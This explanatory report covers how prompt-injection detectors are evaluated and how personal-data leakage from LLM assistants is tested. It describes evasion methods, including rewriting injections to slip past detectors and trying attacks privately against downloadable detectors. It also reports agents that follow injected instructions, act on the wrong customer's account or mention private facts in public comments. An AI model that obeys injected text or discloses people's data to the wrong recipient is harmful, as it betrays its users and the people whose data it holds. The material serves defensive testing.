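A developer who is still training a detector can check how well it transfers. The usual check is cross-validation, which splits the collected texts into, for example, five parts, trains the detector on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Because every part contains texts from every source, the developer always tests the detector on sources it was trained on. Fomin compared this with leaving out each of 17 datasets in turn, the method that produced the probe's detection rates for each kind of attack.

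| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

A drop in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the chance of a random harmless text outscoring a random attack rises from 0.4% to 8.8%, about 22 times as high. Testing on held-out data from the same sources does not reveal this drop. With Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's held-out test gave an AUC of 0.997.

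The gap between a detector's accuracy on datasets it trained on and on datasets it didn't varies a lot. On one public collection of attacks and harmless texts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when Fomin excluded that collection from training. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Performance on a dataset can also depend on which model's activations the probe reads. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks without having trained on them, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

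Fomin suspected that the probes had partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so a probe could score well by learning, for example, that texts resembling old emails from the company Enron are harmless. That rule would fail badly on emails that contain injected instructions. The activations did contain the information needed for such shortcuts, because a second classifier used them to identify a text's source dataset correctly 89.1% of the time.

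But the shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points for five datasets with a fair number of both attacks and harmless texts. In a related type of probe, removing 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The worst, which removed the directions in the activations that best identified each dataset, lowered it by 1.75 points. This remedy improved results on LLMail's emails by 21.4 points but worsened them on InjecAgent by 34.4, probably because some of the removed directions also helped to identify attacks.

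Testing a detector on a dataset left out of training can still overestimate how well it handles new attacks if the training data includes a similar dataset. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, averaged 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time and 44.6% with both left out. For indirect injections, leaving out the whole category made almost no further difference. Developers who want to know how a detector would handle a new kind of attack therefore need to test it with a whole kind left out of training, as well as with single datasets left out.

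*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI that fixes one threshold at a low false-positive rate and tests whether it transfers to left-out datasets. Outsiders usually can't retrain a finished detector, so the nearest substitute is to test it on newly written data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that came from no public benchmark. The paper suggests that training data may have included benchmark prompts, but the new prompts may also be harder.

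### The same page in several forms

Liu's benchmarks differ in their attacks, subjects and formats, so any of these could explain a change in ranking between them. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held the content fixed and varied only the form. They work at the AI search company Perplexity and two US universities. Their preprint, like Liu's, dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

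Their benchmark has 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't succeed by recognising topics or writing styles. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a real website that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Each page exists as HTML (the code behind a web page), as Markdown (simplified text), as an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use) and as a screenshot. The researchers checked that the injection remained in every version.

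They prompted sixteen language models to act as detectors on the three text versions and trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. Between HTML and Markdown, the rankings of these seventeen detectors had a τ of 0.79, so about nine pairs in ten kept their order. This is far more agreement than Liu found between benchmarks, but changing only the form still reversed some comparisons. For example, GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but worse on the other two versions.

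The form also affected which attacks the models caught. Detection rates were about 14 to 16 points lower on Markdown for attacks that assign the model a new role, promise it extra tools or override its preferences, but only 4 points lower for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. GPT-OSS, an openly available model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single version and 87.7% when a flag on any of the three versions counted as a detection. An operator who combined the versions this way would also get the false alarms from all three.

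BrowseSafe-Guard had the highest F1 on every text version, from 93.0 to 98.3 out of 100, and flagged 1.35% of harmless HTML pages, compared with 14.3% for GPT-6 Astra, the best prompted model. However, BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same benchmark, just as PIGuard was trained on BIPIA. Its scores are good evidence of how it would handle similar web pages but weak evidence of how it would handle account records or support emails.

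The real injections make this benchmark more realistic than Liu's, but its selection process probably makes detection look easier than it is. A classifier and a list of search patterns picked out the candidate pages. Three large models then classified each page twice, and Chen and colleagues kept only pages labeled as containing an injection at least four of the six times. The data therefore probably lacks attacks that these models tend to miss. One of the three, GPT-5.5, was also among the models tested.

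The dates of the real injections show how quickly a benchmark can become outdated. The researchers classified each injection by its type, its place on the page and its goal. They had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. A benchmark frozen at the end of 2025 would have lacked 133 of the 614, more than a fifth.

### Detecting an injection and resisting it

A high detection score also doesn't guarantee that a model would be safe as the agent itself. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models two separate jobs on the same attacked pages. In the detection job, the model said whether the page contained an injection. In the other, it carried out a user's task, and GPT-5.4 judged whether it had followed the injection. The models followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of them (74.15%) the same model had flagged the page in the detection job.

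This percentage covers only the cases in which a model followed an injection, so it doesn't mean that models follow three quarters of the injections they detect. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of the pages with valid results, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. Llama-3.1-8B more often failed to notice the attack, and it followed the injection without noticing it on 18.95% of pages.

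The result is a reason to run detection as a separate step. If each model had screened the page before acting as the agent, and the software had blocked the pages it flagged, the 8,182 injections would not have reached the agent. The software would also have blocked many harmless pages, since most of the prompted models flagged more than a tenth of them. A company choosing a model for its assistant needs to test the model as an agent, because a detection score doesn't show which instructions the model will follow.

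A model can also follow an injection without fully achieving the attacker's goal. On a separate sample of 1,024 tasks, the researchers checked whether the attacker's whole goal was achieved, and the original injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on only 2.05%. The samples differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the difference may come from counting partial compliance in one test and only complete success in the other.

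## Bypass rates and what they measure

A bypass rate is the share of attacks that a detector classifies as harmless. It can include attacks that no longer work, because altering an injection to get past a detector may also stop it from influencing the model. It can also include attacks that the detector would have missed without any alteration.

### Four rates from one test

Suppose a tester runs 100 injections through the broadband company's detector, alters each one while trying to preserve its purpose, and runs them again.

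| | Caught after alteration | Missed after alteration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught unaltered | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Missed unaltered | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The detector misses 30 of the 100 unaltered attacks and 60 of the altered ones, so its bypass rate rises from 30% to 60%. Alteration gets 30 of the 70 attacks it first caught past the detector, an evasion rate of 43%. If half of the 60 altered attacks that get through still work on the model, the attacker succeeds in 30 cases out of 100.

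The bypass rate can be much higher than the evasion rate among attacks first caught. If a detector catches ten of 100 attacks, and still catches nine of those ten after alteration, its bypass rate is 91% because 91 of the 100 get through. Its evasion rate is only 10% because alteration gets just one of the ten caught attacks through. A company deciding whether to rely on the detector needs the bypass rate, while the evasion rate is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the alteration fools the classifier.

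The success rate also needs a baseline. If 24 of the 30 attacks that passed the detector unaltered would have worked, altering the attacks doubled the bypass rate but increased successful attacks only from 24 to 30.

To calculate what share of the attacks a detector first caught will evade it once altered, a tester has to run the same attacks with and without the alteration. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas altered about 210 attacks in a way designed to mislead an LLM judge. The judge's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%, but that net change combines 31 attacks it newly missed with 10 it newly caught. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 108 more attacks after the same alteration, and its miss rate fell from 55.7% to 4.3%. A bypass rate therefore describes one detector facing one kind of alteration, and may be very different for another detector.

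### Altered text in PIDS-Bench

One stress set in PIDS-Bench contains 405 attacks with altered spelling or characters. The table compares the detection rates that Shire and Kim report for this set and for the attacks in the main test. Both rates are based on each detector's default threshold or verdict.

| Detector | Main test | Altered attacks | Bypass rate on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
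| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 32.3% | 67.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.0% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 85.8% | 90.6% | 9.4% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% | 3.0% |

Shire and Kim picked out the 405 test attacks that already contained such alterations, rather than altering copies of the other attacks in the main test. The 405 may also differ from the rest in the requests they contain and how those requests are made, so the results don't establish that alteration itself hides attacks from Prompt Guard 2 and exposes them to the other three.

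If the altered set contains a different mix of attacks from the main test, alteration can appear to raise the detection rate even when it makes every kind of attack harder to catch. Suppose a detector catches 95% of explicit orders and 60% of subtler attacks, and alteration lowers both rates by five percentage points. The detector catches 77.5% of attacks in a main test split equally between the two kinds, but 86.5% in an altered set where 90% are explicit orders.

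The 405 attacks also appear to be among the main test's 2,070. Leaving them out changes the main-test rate to about 38.0% for Prompt Guard 2 and 84.6% for ProtectAI v2. This widens the gaps slightly, but the comparison is still between different attacks. To isolate the effect of alteration, a tester would have to run each attack both altered and unaltered.

The three detectors that Shire and Kim trained caught between 96.5% and 98.8% of the altered attacks. The training data contained the same kinds of alteration, so these rates do not show how well the detectors would handle a new kind.

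### How confident detectors are when they miss

If missed attacks tended to have middling scores, an operator could send doubtful texts to a human. *Confidently Wrong* examines whether they do. Biswas tested ProtectAI v2 and both Prompt Guard 2 models, setting each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a collection of direct injections. The same thresholds then applied to jailbreaks and to injections placed in BIPIA's emails and tables. For the m attacks that a detector missed, with scores s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>m</sub>, Biswas calculated the severity:

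S = [(1 − s<sub>1</sub>) + … + (1 − s<sub>m</sub>)] / m

A severity near 1 means the missed attacks scored close to zero. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97% across the tests, but severity was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. An operator who reviewed only the texts with middling scores would have found few of the missed attacks.

The thresholds explain part of this result. A missed attack scores below the threshold t, so S must exceed 1 − t. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had a threshold of 0.004, which forces S above 0.996 however the detector behaves. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks' scores averaged between 0.001 and 0.007, two to thirty times lower than the thresholds.

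A detector can also give an attack a very low score and still separate it from harmless text. Biswas ran an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on injections that change the form of an answer, such as its language. The judge missed 80.5% of them with a severity of 1.000, but its AUC was 0.909, so most of these attacks scored higher than most harmless documents, and the judge would have caught many more with a lower threshold.

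Changing the threshold would not help the encoders in the same way. On these injections, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an AUC of 0.625. At its original threshold, it missed 69.3% of the injections and flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. When Biswas reset the threshold to flag only 1% of those documents, the model missed 96.0% of the injections. ProtectAI v2 had an AUC of 0.424, which is worse than random guessing.

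Biswas also shows that calibration error, a common measure, can conceal missed attacks. Calibration error measures the gap between a detector's scores and the actual share of attacks among texts with similar scores. On injected scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had a low calibration error of 0.06. But the test contained only 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so scoring every attack at zero could have added at most 60/838, or about 0.07, to the error.

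Biswas reports an error of 0.91 on the attacks alone and calls the detector miscalibrated. That error mostly reflects the attacks' low scores and doesn't establish miscalibration. If 100 texts each score 0.1 and ten of them are attacks, the scores are perfectly calibrated, yet the error on those ten attacks is 0.9.

### When evasion weakens the attack

Biswas next used an automated rewriter to make 91 BIPIA injections less conspicuous. For each detector, Biswas used the version of each injection that scored lowest. The original was one of the candidates, so the miss rate could not fall. Biswas then gave the selected versions to Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to test whether the injected instructions still took effect. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

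| Outcome | Prompt Guard 2, larger | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed unaltered | 54 of 91 (59.3%) | 59 of 91 (64.8%) |
| Missed after rewriting | 90 of 91 (98.9%) | 79 of 91 (86.8%) |
| Missed after rewriting, among those first caught | 36 of 37 (97.3%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
| Missed after rewriting and still working | 14 of 91 (15.4%) | 15 of 91 (16.5%) |

Prompt Guard 2 missed 98.9% of the rewritten attacks, but only 15.4% both passed the detector and worked on the model. The rewritten wording was harder to detect but also less effective. Before rewriting, 38.5% of the injections worked on the model, compared with 15.4% of the rewritten versions selected for Prompt Guard 2 and 19.8% of those selected for ProtectAI v2.

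Biswas overstates the rewriter's effect in concluding that it can turn about one injection in six into a working attack that gets past the detector. Of the 90 attacks that got past Prompt Guard 2, 54 would have done so without rewriting. In a larger test of 210 injections without rewriting, 23% got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked on the same model. For ProtectAI v2, the figure was 29%. An attacker might therefore have succeeded less often by rewriting every injection than by rewriting none.

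The samples are too small to settle this. The 95% confidence interval for the 15.4% runs from 8.8% to 23.1%, and each of the seven categories had only 13 injections. In one category, where the injections tell the model to put emoji in its answer, all 13 worked before rewriting. After rewriting, nine still passed ProtectAI v2 and worked, with an interval of 46% to 92% for that rate. In three other categories, none did. Biswas also used only one rewriter and treats the overall rates as lower bounds, since a stronger rewriter would probably keep more attacks working.

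The test inputs were also much shorter than most real documents. Half of the emails and tables with injections had 19 tokens or fewer, compared with 1,200 in the example email from the broadband company's mailbox. The results might differ on longer text.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses attacks written before anyone sees how the detector responds to them. PIDS-Bench and Liu's benchmarks are static. Testers can rerun exactly the same attacks, so static tests are good for comparing detectors and for checking that an update hasn't made one worse.

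In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. The bypass rate depends on what the attacker knows and how many attempts the tester allows. An attacker may learn only whether the detector blocked a text, or may be able to read the detector's score or inspect its weights. Biswas's test was only weakly adaptive because the rewriter produced just four new versions of each attack, and their scores affected the selection but not the rewriting.

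Static results are easier to reproduce, but they tend to overstate how well the detector works, because an adaptive attacker can use the same fixed attacks and change them only when that helps. But a tester with a poor method or little time may find fewer successful attacks than a good static collection contains. A low adaptive bypass rate is therefore convincing only if the tester had enough knowledge, skill and attempts to find a weakness.

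Published results suggest that attack success rates can differ greatly between static and adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke most of twelve published defences with success rates above 90%, although the original tests of most of those defences had found rates near zero. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) evaded six detection systems, with success rates of up to 100%.

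Static tests can also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness evaluations, meaning they scored too close to the maximum to show further improvement. OpenAI responded by training a separate model to search for weaknesses automatically. Likewise, if several detectors catch every attack in a fixed benchmark, the benchmark can no longer show which of them would be hardest to evade.

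### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The formula for blocked tasks also gives the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each with probability p:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

For example, a detector that catches 95% of attacks has a 5% chance of missing each one. Under this formula, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it.

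Attempts are rarely independent. Most detectors give the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked email unchanged gains nothing. Similar attacks also tend to fail for the same reason. But an attacker who learns from failures may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. The defender can also learn, for example by blocking a sender after several suspicious emails.

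Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, provide a way to test the formula. They come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. According to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), attacks succeeded with a probability of 0.2% in one attempt and 2.0% across 15. The formula predicts

1 − (1 − 0.002)<sup>15</sup> ≈ 3.0%

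Rounding doesn't explain the difference. Even if the one-attempt rate were 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would predict 2.2%.

The formula would overestimate the success of repeated attempts if some targets were much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt had a 6% chance of succeeding against one target in 30 and no chance against the rest. The average success rate for one attempt would be 0.2%, as Anthropic found. After 15 attempts on each target, the attacker would have succeeded against about 60% of the weak targets and none of the others, or 2.0% of all targets. Other numbers could also produce Anthropic's results, but this example shows why the average rate for one attempt isn't enough to predict how often repeated attempts will succeed.

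Used in reverse, the formula underestimates instead. It converts the 2.0% rate across 15 attempts to a one-attempt rate of 0.13%, about a third below the reported 0.2%.

These attack success rates measure the behaviour of a whole AI agent system, so they can't be read as detector bypass rates. The next Opus model, Claude Opus 5.5, did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection evaluation that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports for it.

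Other models are far less resistant. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's public results, in which attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts and Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Under the formula, a one-attempt success rate of only 17% is enough to reach 94.3%. A one-attempt test could therefore give a reassuring result for a model that a persistent attacker would nearly always compromise.

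### What a detector still contributes

A detector can reduce the number of successful attacks even if some attackers evade it. *Confidently Wrong* reports this reduction for the 210 injections that were not rewritten. Without a detector, 41% of them worked on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Detector | Working attacks caught | All attacks that passed and worked | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 40% | 25% | 14.5% |
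| ProtectAI v2 | 36% | 26% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 3% | 40% | 2.7% |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 model noticeably reduced successful attacks, but it also raised many false alarms. ProtectAI v2 seems to have stopped almost as many attacks, but it flagged a larger share of the harmless documents than of the working attacks. Blocking 40% of all documents at random would have stopped slightly more attacks than ProtectAI v2 did. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model was also close to random on these documents, but it flagged far fewer of them.

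Biswas found no clear evidence that the detectors were better at catching attacks that worked than attacks that failed. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, 37% of the attacks it caught would have worked on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 44% of those it missed, and the confidence intervals overlap. On these data, a detector that catches 40% of attacks should prevent about 40% of those that would have worked.

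A detector may contribute more alongside other safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards and in none of 129 test scenarios with Auto Mode. Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and separately blocks dangerous actions. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

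These figures don't separate the improvement due to scanning the input from that due to blocking actions. The attack success rate also varied by model. With no added safeguards, it was 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, about a quarter of the rate for Opus 5.

An attacker has to beat both layers. The Decoder adds that the attacker has to beat them independently, but the layers' failures may be related. If each layer lets through 10% of attacks, the combination lets through 1% when the failures are unrelated and 10% when the same attacks defeat both. An action check that ignores the email's wording and checks only where the account details are going probably has different weaknesses from an input detector.

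The detector's benefit is also much greater when the model is worse at resisting injections by itself. Suppose the broadband company's assistant receives 10,000 injections among ten million texts, and its detector catches 60% of injections and flags 1% of harmless texts. If the model would follow 0.2% of the injections, the detector prevents 12 successful attacks and blocks about 99,900 harmless texts, or more than 8,000 for each attack it prevents. If the model would follow 17%, the detector prevents 1,020 successful attacks and blocks the same number of harmless texts, or about 98 for each attack it prevents.

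A detector can also help identify attackers who try repeatedly, because their failed attempts leave evidence. An attacker who sends 20 emails past a detector that catches 95% of attacks will trigger about 19 flags. A harmless customer who sends 20 messages, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering three or more. With separate software to count each sender's flags, the company could investigate senders who accumulate them, even if most individual flags are false. Some harmless customers would also accumulate flags, particularly those who often write about security.

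A company that uses a public detector can't assume that an attacker will trigger flags before succeeding. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or ProtectAI v2 and test attacks on it privately, so the first attack email the company receives may already be able to get past the detector.

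## Testing for leakage of personal data

Blocking injections prevents only some leaks of personal data from an LLM application, because only one of the four main routes depends on an injection.

### Four routes

A model can memorise personal data during training and repeat it later. If the company fine-tuned its model on old support chats, a customer who asked for help wording a complaint might get a draft containing a real person's phone number. Her request contains nothing for an injection detector to flag. A detector might catch some deliberate attempts to extract training data, but a plain question about a named person isn't an injection. The company could remove identifiers before training, but *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that automatic removal from medical and legal texts left some identifiers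 in place and also deleted harmless text.

The assistant can also retrieve a record that the user is not allowed to see, as with the two Sarah Khans. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a general question about radiation therapy with details from a patient's file. Neither the question nor the file contains instructions, so a detector has nothing to flag in this case either.

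*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreates the Sarah Khan mix-up in τ-bench's retail tasks by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code. When the lookup returned that customer first, agents built on earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Although these errors were changes rather than disclosures, an agent that has opened the wrong account could also disclose its data.

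A better model helps only if it can tell that there are two customers. In simpler tasks, the newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record when the search results showed that one existed, and then didn't act. When the results included only one record and no indication of the other, they acted on it in 93% to 100% of runs. The fix that worked in the retail tasks was to require the customer's street in the lookup and return an account only if the street matched. With this check, agents completed nearly as many tasks as when there was only one such customer, provided the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

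Another remedy is to enforce permissions inside the database. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for document search, cites an experiment in which this cut leakage between organisations from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. If both rates come from 1,000 queries, the difference is only two leaks and could be due to chance. The stronger reason to use database permissions is that a model can't disclose a record the database never returns. Learned filters are less dependable. The survey reports that confidentiality filters caught only 74% of cases when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

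Data can also pass from one conversation to another. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that looks up one user's balance and later mentions it to someone else. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), an experiment called MemLeak traced such leaks to a shared memory that returned one user's entries to another. Storing each user's entries separately, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owns the returned entries could each block the leak. An injection detector couldn't block it, because the second user's question is harmless and the stored entry is ordinary customer data.

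A detector has an attack to flag only when an injected instruction makes the agent send data out. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on a fictitious banking agent in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. Most of the models they tricked still withheld highly sensitive data such as passwords but disclosed other personal data. A test that planted only passwords would therefore have underestimated the leakage.

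### Planting records and searching for them

A leakage test puts fictional data into the application and checks who receives it. The broadband company could fill a copy of its account system with 200 invented customers, including two called Sarah Khan. Each would have an address, a phone number and a balance that appear nowhere else, so a value in an output would identify its record. The tester would also put some of the values in old emails, because the assistant searches the mailbox.

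The tester then assigns permissions. Let R(v) be the set of people who may receive a planted value v. An output o sent to a recipient r is a leak if

o contains v, and r is not in R(v)

If two users are both named Sarah Khan, a reply containing the first user's address is a leak when it goes to the second, but not when it goes to the first.

The tester then asks the assistant ordinary questions, such as where a router will be delivered, to check for mistakes. They also ask hostile questions to check whether it will give one customer's details to another, or obey an injection in an email. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, an agent gave unredacted emails containing planted personal data to someone other than its owner. The tester has to use several accounts and keep the assistant's memory between conversations, because they can't find leaks from one conversation to another if they clear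 it. To test for memorised data, the company would also have to plant records in its fine-tuning data before training, which it can't do with data that a model's original developer used.

Finally, software searches for the planted values in everything the assistant sent, including tool calls, such as one that writes an address in a ticket for an outside contractor. *CanaryBench* (2026) counts a leak only if the planted text appears verbatim, which gives few false alarms but misses a phone number with different spacing. Removing spaces and punctuation before the search would catch that. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) does not count values that the other party wrote first or facts that the person had agreed to share.

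Finding no leaks means little if the assistant never came across the data. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system they had built at Amazon to share lessons, but not private facts, between users. They planted facts about synthetic users in the agents' working files and then searched the memory that other users could read. At most 0.02% of the searches found a private fact. But in the main experiment, the agents opened a file containing planted facts in no more than 26% of attempts, so many of the facts may never have been at risk. Users' document preferences, which they stated openly in the first round, turned up in other users' memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of searches.

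Refusals can also make an assistant look safer than it is. Suppose an assistant refuses 60 of 100 questions and leaks data in 10 of its 40 useful answers. Its leakage rate is 10% overall but 25% among the useful answers. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the PrivacyLens benchmark reports both rates.

The tester also has to try every path to a record. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a live service that, when an agent requested a memory by its ID, checked only the agent's organisation and not whether the agent had permission. After a fix, none of 36 further attempts got through. Since a permission check returns the same result each time for the same request, the number of attempts matters less than whether they covered every path.

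A search for planted text can't find private information that the model has inferred. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested six memory systems on synthetic conversations that, taken together, link a user to a particular service, place and time. No single conversation states the link, but some answers stated it with every system tested. To catch this kind of leak, a tester has to write down the conclusion that the assistant shouldn't reach and have a person or an LLM judge check the answers for it.

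### Personal-data recognisers

A planted-record test works because the tester knows every value in advance. Nobody knows in advance what personal data live traffic will contain, so companies use recognisers, which search for text that looks like personal data. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, uses patterns to find identifiers with a regular format, such as email addresses and card numbers. People's names have no fixed format, so Presidio finds them with a named-entity model, a classifier that uses the surrounding sentence to label words as people, places and so on.

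For each match, Presidio returns the type, the position and a score, and a second component can replace the text with a placeholder. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that the scores aren't probabilities. A pattern match scores 0.85 or 1.0 depending on a checksum, which tests whether the digits of, for example, a card number are consistent with each other. A name's score comes from the named-entity model's confidence. A threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that four in five matches are right, and it may be stricter for names than for card numbers.

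The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine systems on 3,650 real records from a group of UK hospitals. Two clinicians marked the identifiers in each record. The first row below compares the clinicians with each other.

| System | Identifiers found | Flags that were correct |
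|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft Azure de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4 with ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| AnonCAT, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3-8B with five examples | 99.0% | 7.7% |

Llama-3-8B found almost all the identifiers by removing text so broadly that it also deleted much of the medical content. The Azure service did well on every common type of identifier, finding from 91.3% of medical record numbers to 98.1% of dates. Its 97.6% for names is weak evidence about patient names, because 6,870 of the 6,901 names belonged to staff and only 31 to patients.

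Recognisers can also miss personal data written in local formats. Before fine-tuning, AnonCAT found only 23.6% of phone numbers, because it didn't recognise the hospitals' format for internal extensions. Afterwards it found 98.7%. The broadband company would have to check whether a recogniser detects its account numbers.

A recogniser that finds 95% of identifiers can still leave many outputs exposed. If an output contains ten identifiers and misses are independent, the chance that the recogniser misses at least one is

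1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40

To reduce the chance of missing at least one of ten identifiers to 5%, a recogniser would have to find about 99.5% of identifiers, assuming misses are independent. They probably aren't, since a recogniser that doesn't cover a format will miss it every time. For a recogniser that finds 95% of identifiers on average, the chance could range from 5%, if it misses either all ten or none, to 50%, if it never misses more than one in the same output.

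Presidio scored far below 95% in other tests. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) generated synthetic records in 25 languages and ran five recognisers on 1,000 of them. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, which include religion, medical information and dates of birth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. The test covers 51 types of data, many more than Presidio is built to find, and its main measure requires the right type as well as the right text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio found 75% to 78% of identifiers in maths tutoring texts, but only about a quarter of its flags were correct because it often mistook mathematical notation for personal data.

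### Why finding an address isn't enough

Even a perfect recogniser would flag both the correct reply to Sarah Khan and the misdirected one, and blocking both would stop the assistant from confirming deliveries.

The difference is usually described in terms of contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that privacy depends on whether the flow of information follows the norms of the setting where someone shared it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five things that define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes. *Capable but Careless* (2026) explains that a violation is a breach of these norms, and that sending sensitive text is not a violation in itself.

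| Part of the flow | Correct reply | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | The Sarah Khan who lives there | The other Sarah Khan |
| Subject | The Sarah Khan who lives there | The Sarah Khan who lives there |
| Type | Home address | Home address |
| Terms | To confirm a delivery to her | None that allow it |

Revealing an address to the wrong person can be dangerous. The real cases listed in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) include two examples. In 2021, a voicemail from the housing provider Bolton at Home revealed an address to an abuser. In 2023, Charnwood Borough Council sent a letter containing a person's new address to their old address. A recogniser would have found an address in both messages, but it would also find one in many harmless messages.

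Some recognisers use part of the context. *CAPID* (2026) trains a model to find personal data and to judge whether each item is relevant to the user's question, which it does with 93% accuracy. This could remove details that an answer doesn't need, but a relevant detail may still be one that the application shouldn't disclose. For example, an address is relevant to a question about a delivery whichever Sarah Khan lives there.

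The planted-record test checks who receives the data, but a list of permitted recipients leaves out the terms on which they may receive it. An engineer may receive a customer's address to install a router, but not to sell her a burglar alarm. To cover this, the tester would have to list permitted purposes as well as recipients.

### Agents that share too much

An agent can also leak data it is allowed to use by passing on more than the task requires. None of the four routes covers this case, and database permissions don't prevent it because the agent needs access to do its job. Two benchmarks measure how often it happens.

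*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and the programming site GitLab. Each task came with a synthetic conversation or document containing the facts the agent needed and a sensitive fact it didn't. In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code, and the conversation also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. The agent approved the code but mentioned the absence in its public comment. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether an agent had leaked the sensitive fact, because some of these facts were too general for a keyword search.

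Most of the models leaked a sensitive fact in 12% to 46% of tasks. These rates are out of date because the models were from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 generations. When asked whether sharing a fact would be appropriate, the models gave answers that suggested better privacy than they showed as agents, and this probably still applies to newer models. Instructing the models to reason about privacy reduced leakage considerably with little loss in task performance, but having another model filter the data first was ineffective.

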